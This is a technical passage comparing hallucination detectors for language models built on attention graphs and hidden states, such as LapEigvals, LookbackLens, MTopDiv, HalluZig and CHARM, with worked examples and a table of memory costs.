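We might expect Laplacian eigenvalues to transfer better because they are defined the same way in every model. However, the length of the original LapEigvals vector depends on the number of layers and heads, so it can't be used directly across models that differ in these. Deng and colleagues' version symmetrises the attention map, takes the smallest non-trivial Laplacian eigenvalues and averages over heads, whereas LapEigvals uses the largest eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian.

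Averaging over heads probably makes the problem worse, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as may have happened with AttentionScore. The CHORD result is evidence against one simple way of making Laplacian features portable, but the directed eigenvalues and sink scores remain untested in this setting.

CHORD uses hidden states. It pads the vectors of different models to the same length, cuts each vector into blocks and treats every combination of layer, token and block as a point in a graph. A network learns how much each pair of points should influence each other, based on their positions and how similar their contents are. During training, the method repeatedly holds out one of the source models and favours updates that also improve results on that model.

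On the three Llama targets, removing this training procedure lowered the average AUROC by 0.067 to 0.080, and replacing the learned relations lowered it by 0.087 to 0.100.

Deng and colleagues credit LapEigvals with the idea that relations between tokens carry information about hallucination. In a preliminary test, a classifier trained on one model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on another model. A classifier trained on features based on distances between tokens' hidden states reached 0.62 to 0.67.

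This gain could come from averaging hidden states rather than from the relations. The formula uses the distances only as weights in that average, so the resulting vector is still in the model's own coordinates. Comparing the weighted average with an unweighted one over the same tokens would show whether the distances matter.

When no labelled answers are available for a new model, a LapEigvals or hidden-state probe trained on another model family is not a useful starting point for monitoring it. Semantic entropy works moderately well in this setting, but it requires extra generations.

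### The lookback ratio

Several detectors use the attention graph without computing a Laplacian. The simplest, LookbackLens, uses the lookback ratio, which Binkowski and colleagues describe as measuring how much attention a model gives to the relevant parts of its input when answering from a supplied text. For each answer token, the ratio is the average attention weight on the input tokens divided by the sum of that average and the average weight on the answer tokens so far. LookbackLens feeds the ratios from all heads to a logistic regression, which gives 1,024 features for Llama-3.1-8B.

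This example uses the map *A* from the first section, with tokens 1 and 2 as the prompt. Token 3's attention averages 0.4 on the prompt tokens and is 0.2 on itself, so its ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Token 4's attention averages 0.4 on the prompt tokens and 0.1 on the two answer tokens, so its ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.80.

The lookback ratio is closely related to sink scores. Prompt tokens can attend only to the prompt, so the rows of the two prompt tokens contribute exactly 2 to the combined sum of the first two columns of *A*. Those columns sum to 2.4 and 1.2, so the remaining 1.6 is the attention that the answer gives to the prompt. We can therefore compute this total from sink scores if we know which tokens belong to the prompt. SinkProbe and LapEigvals sort their values, which removes the information about which values belong to prompt tokens.

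LookbackLens sometimes outperformed LapEigvals in the 2026 experiments on attention sinks. On Mistral-Nemo's answers to GSM8K, it scored about 0.841, compared with 0.804 for LapEigvals. The difference could easily be noise because that dataset has so few wrong answers.

### Spanning trees and persistence

MTopDiv, the topological score used in the TOHA detector, measures how closely an answer is connected to its prompt. It gives each edge a length of 1 minus its attention weight and treats the whole prompt as a single point. It then finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to that point. The score is this total length, so a higher score means the answer is more loosely connected to the prompt.

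In *A*, the shortest edge from token 3 leads to token 1 and has length 0.5. The shortest edge from token 4 leads to token 2 and has length 0.4, so the total is 0.9. In *B*, the map from the previous section with the same directed eigenvalues, the lengths are 0.25 and 0.35, so the total is 0.6. MTopDiv can therefore separate two maps that have the same LapEigvals features. The lookback ratio can't separate them, because each answer token gives 0.8 of its attention to the prompt in both maps.

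The tree in *B* is shorter because each answer token concentrates its attention on one prompt token, which doesn't mean that the answer uses the prompt more. An attention sink can have the same effect. If an answer token gives 0.9 of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, it has an edge of length 0.1 to the prompt, even though it gets almost no information from the marker.

In the attention-sink experiments, MTopDiv had its clearest advantage over LapEigvals on Phi-3.5's answers to TruthfulQA, where it scored about 0.797 and LapEigvals scored 0.755. On SQuADv2 with the same model, the scores were 0.780 and 0.767. These results aren't typical, since they were the only two cases in which MTopDiv beat SinkProbe.

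HalluZig also uses the order of the layers. It applies zigzag persistence, which tracks connected pieces and loops through a sequence of graphs whose edges may appear and disappear. This distinguishes a loop that lasts for many layers from one that lasts for only a few. LapEigvals computes its features separately for each layer, so they don't directly represent how long these structures last.

### Learning what to read from the graph

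Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues train a graph neural network to find useful patterns instead of choosing a statistic in advance. Their detector, CHARM, represents tokens as nodes and attention as edges, with features from both attention scores and hidden activations. In each round, every token updates its features using the information that arrives through its edges. CHARM therefore combines attention and hidden-state evidence within the graph instead of averaging a separate score from each.

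A small calculation shows how this extends the Laplacian features. Every token starts with the value 1. In each round, a token's new value is the sum of the values of the tokens that attend to it, weighted by their attention. After one round, the values are the column sums, which are the main input to the directed eigenvalues. The column sums are 2.4, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for both *A* and *B*.

After a second round, the first two tokens have values of 3.41 and 0.51 in *A* but 3.32 and 0.60 in *B*. The network can now distinguish the maps because each token's value also depends on how much attention the tokens attending to it receive.

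Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can reproduce earlier attention-based heuristics with suitable weights. The proof doesn't guarantee that CHARM will learn those weights from a few hundred answers. With so little data, a logistic regression on a fixed set of features may be safer.

### Memory and computing time

Hidden states have a large advantage in memory. The table shows what Llama-3.1-8B would have to keep for a text of 2,000 tokens if every number takes two bytes and the attention maps include their zeros:

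| Stored data | Memory |
|---|---|
| All 1,024 attention maps | 8.2 GB |
| The 32 maps of one layer | 256 MB |
| Column sums and self-attention weights for all heads | 8.2 MB |
| The 100 largest directed eigenvalues of each head | 205 KB |
| Three hidden vectors from each of eight layers | 197 KB |
| One hidden vector | 8 KB |

The full set of maps takes a million times as much memory as one hidden vector, and the ratio grows with the length of the text. Binkowski and colleagues collected their maps on a single 40 GB GPU. The model's weights take about 16 GB at two bytes each, so the remaining memory could hold all the maps for a text of at most about 3,400 tokens.

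LapEigvals with 100 eigenvalues per head uses 102,400 numbers, close to the 98,304 that the hidden-state probe for tool calls would use on the same model. The methods differ in what the software must compute to obtain these numbers. Processing one layer at a time reduces the peak memory for LapEigvals from gigabytes to a few hundred megabytes, which makes it practical for moderately long texts. A hidden-state probe also works with fast attention implementations that never store an attention map.

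The symmetrised Laplacian requires further computation after the attention maps are extracted. Noël and his co-authors cut this step from 3.3 seconds to 19 milliseconds per example by using an iterative method on small parts of the graph. They call the shortcut Fast-Fiedler, so the faster time probably applies to the Fiedler value. The high-frequency ratio and spectral entropy need many more eigenvectors, so a probe that uses all five statistics may take longer.

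The shortcut also changes the quantity being measured, since a small part of a graph can be well connected even if the whole graph has a bottleneck, and vice versa. A detector trained on exact Fiedler values would therefore need retraining, or at least a new threshold, before it could use the shortcut.
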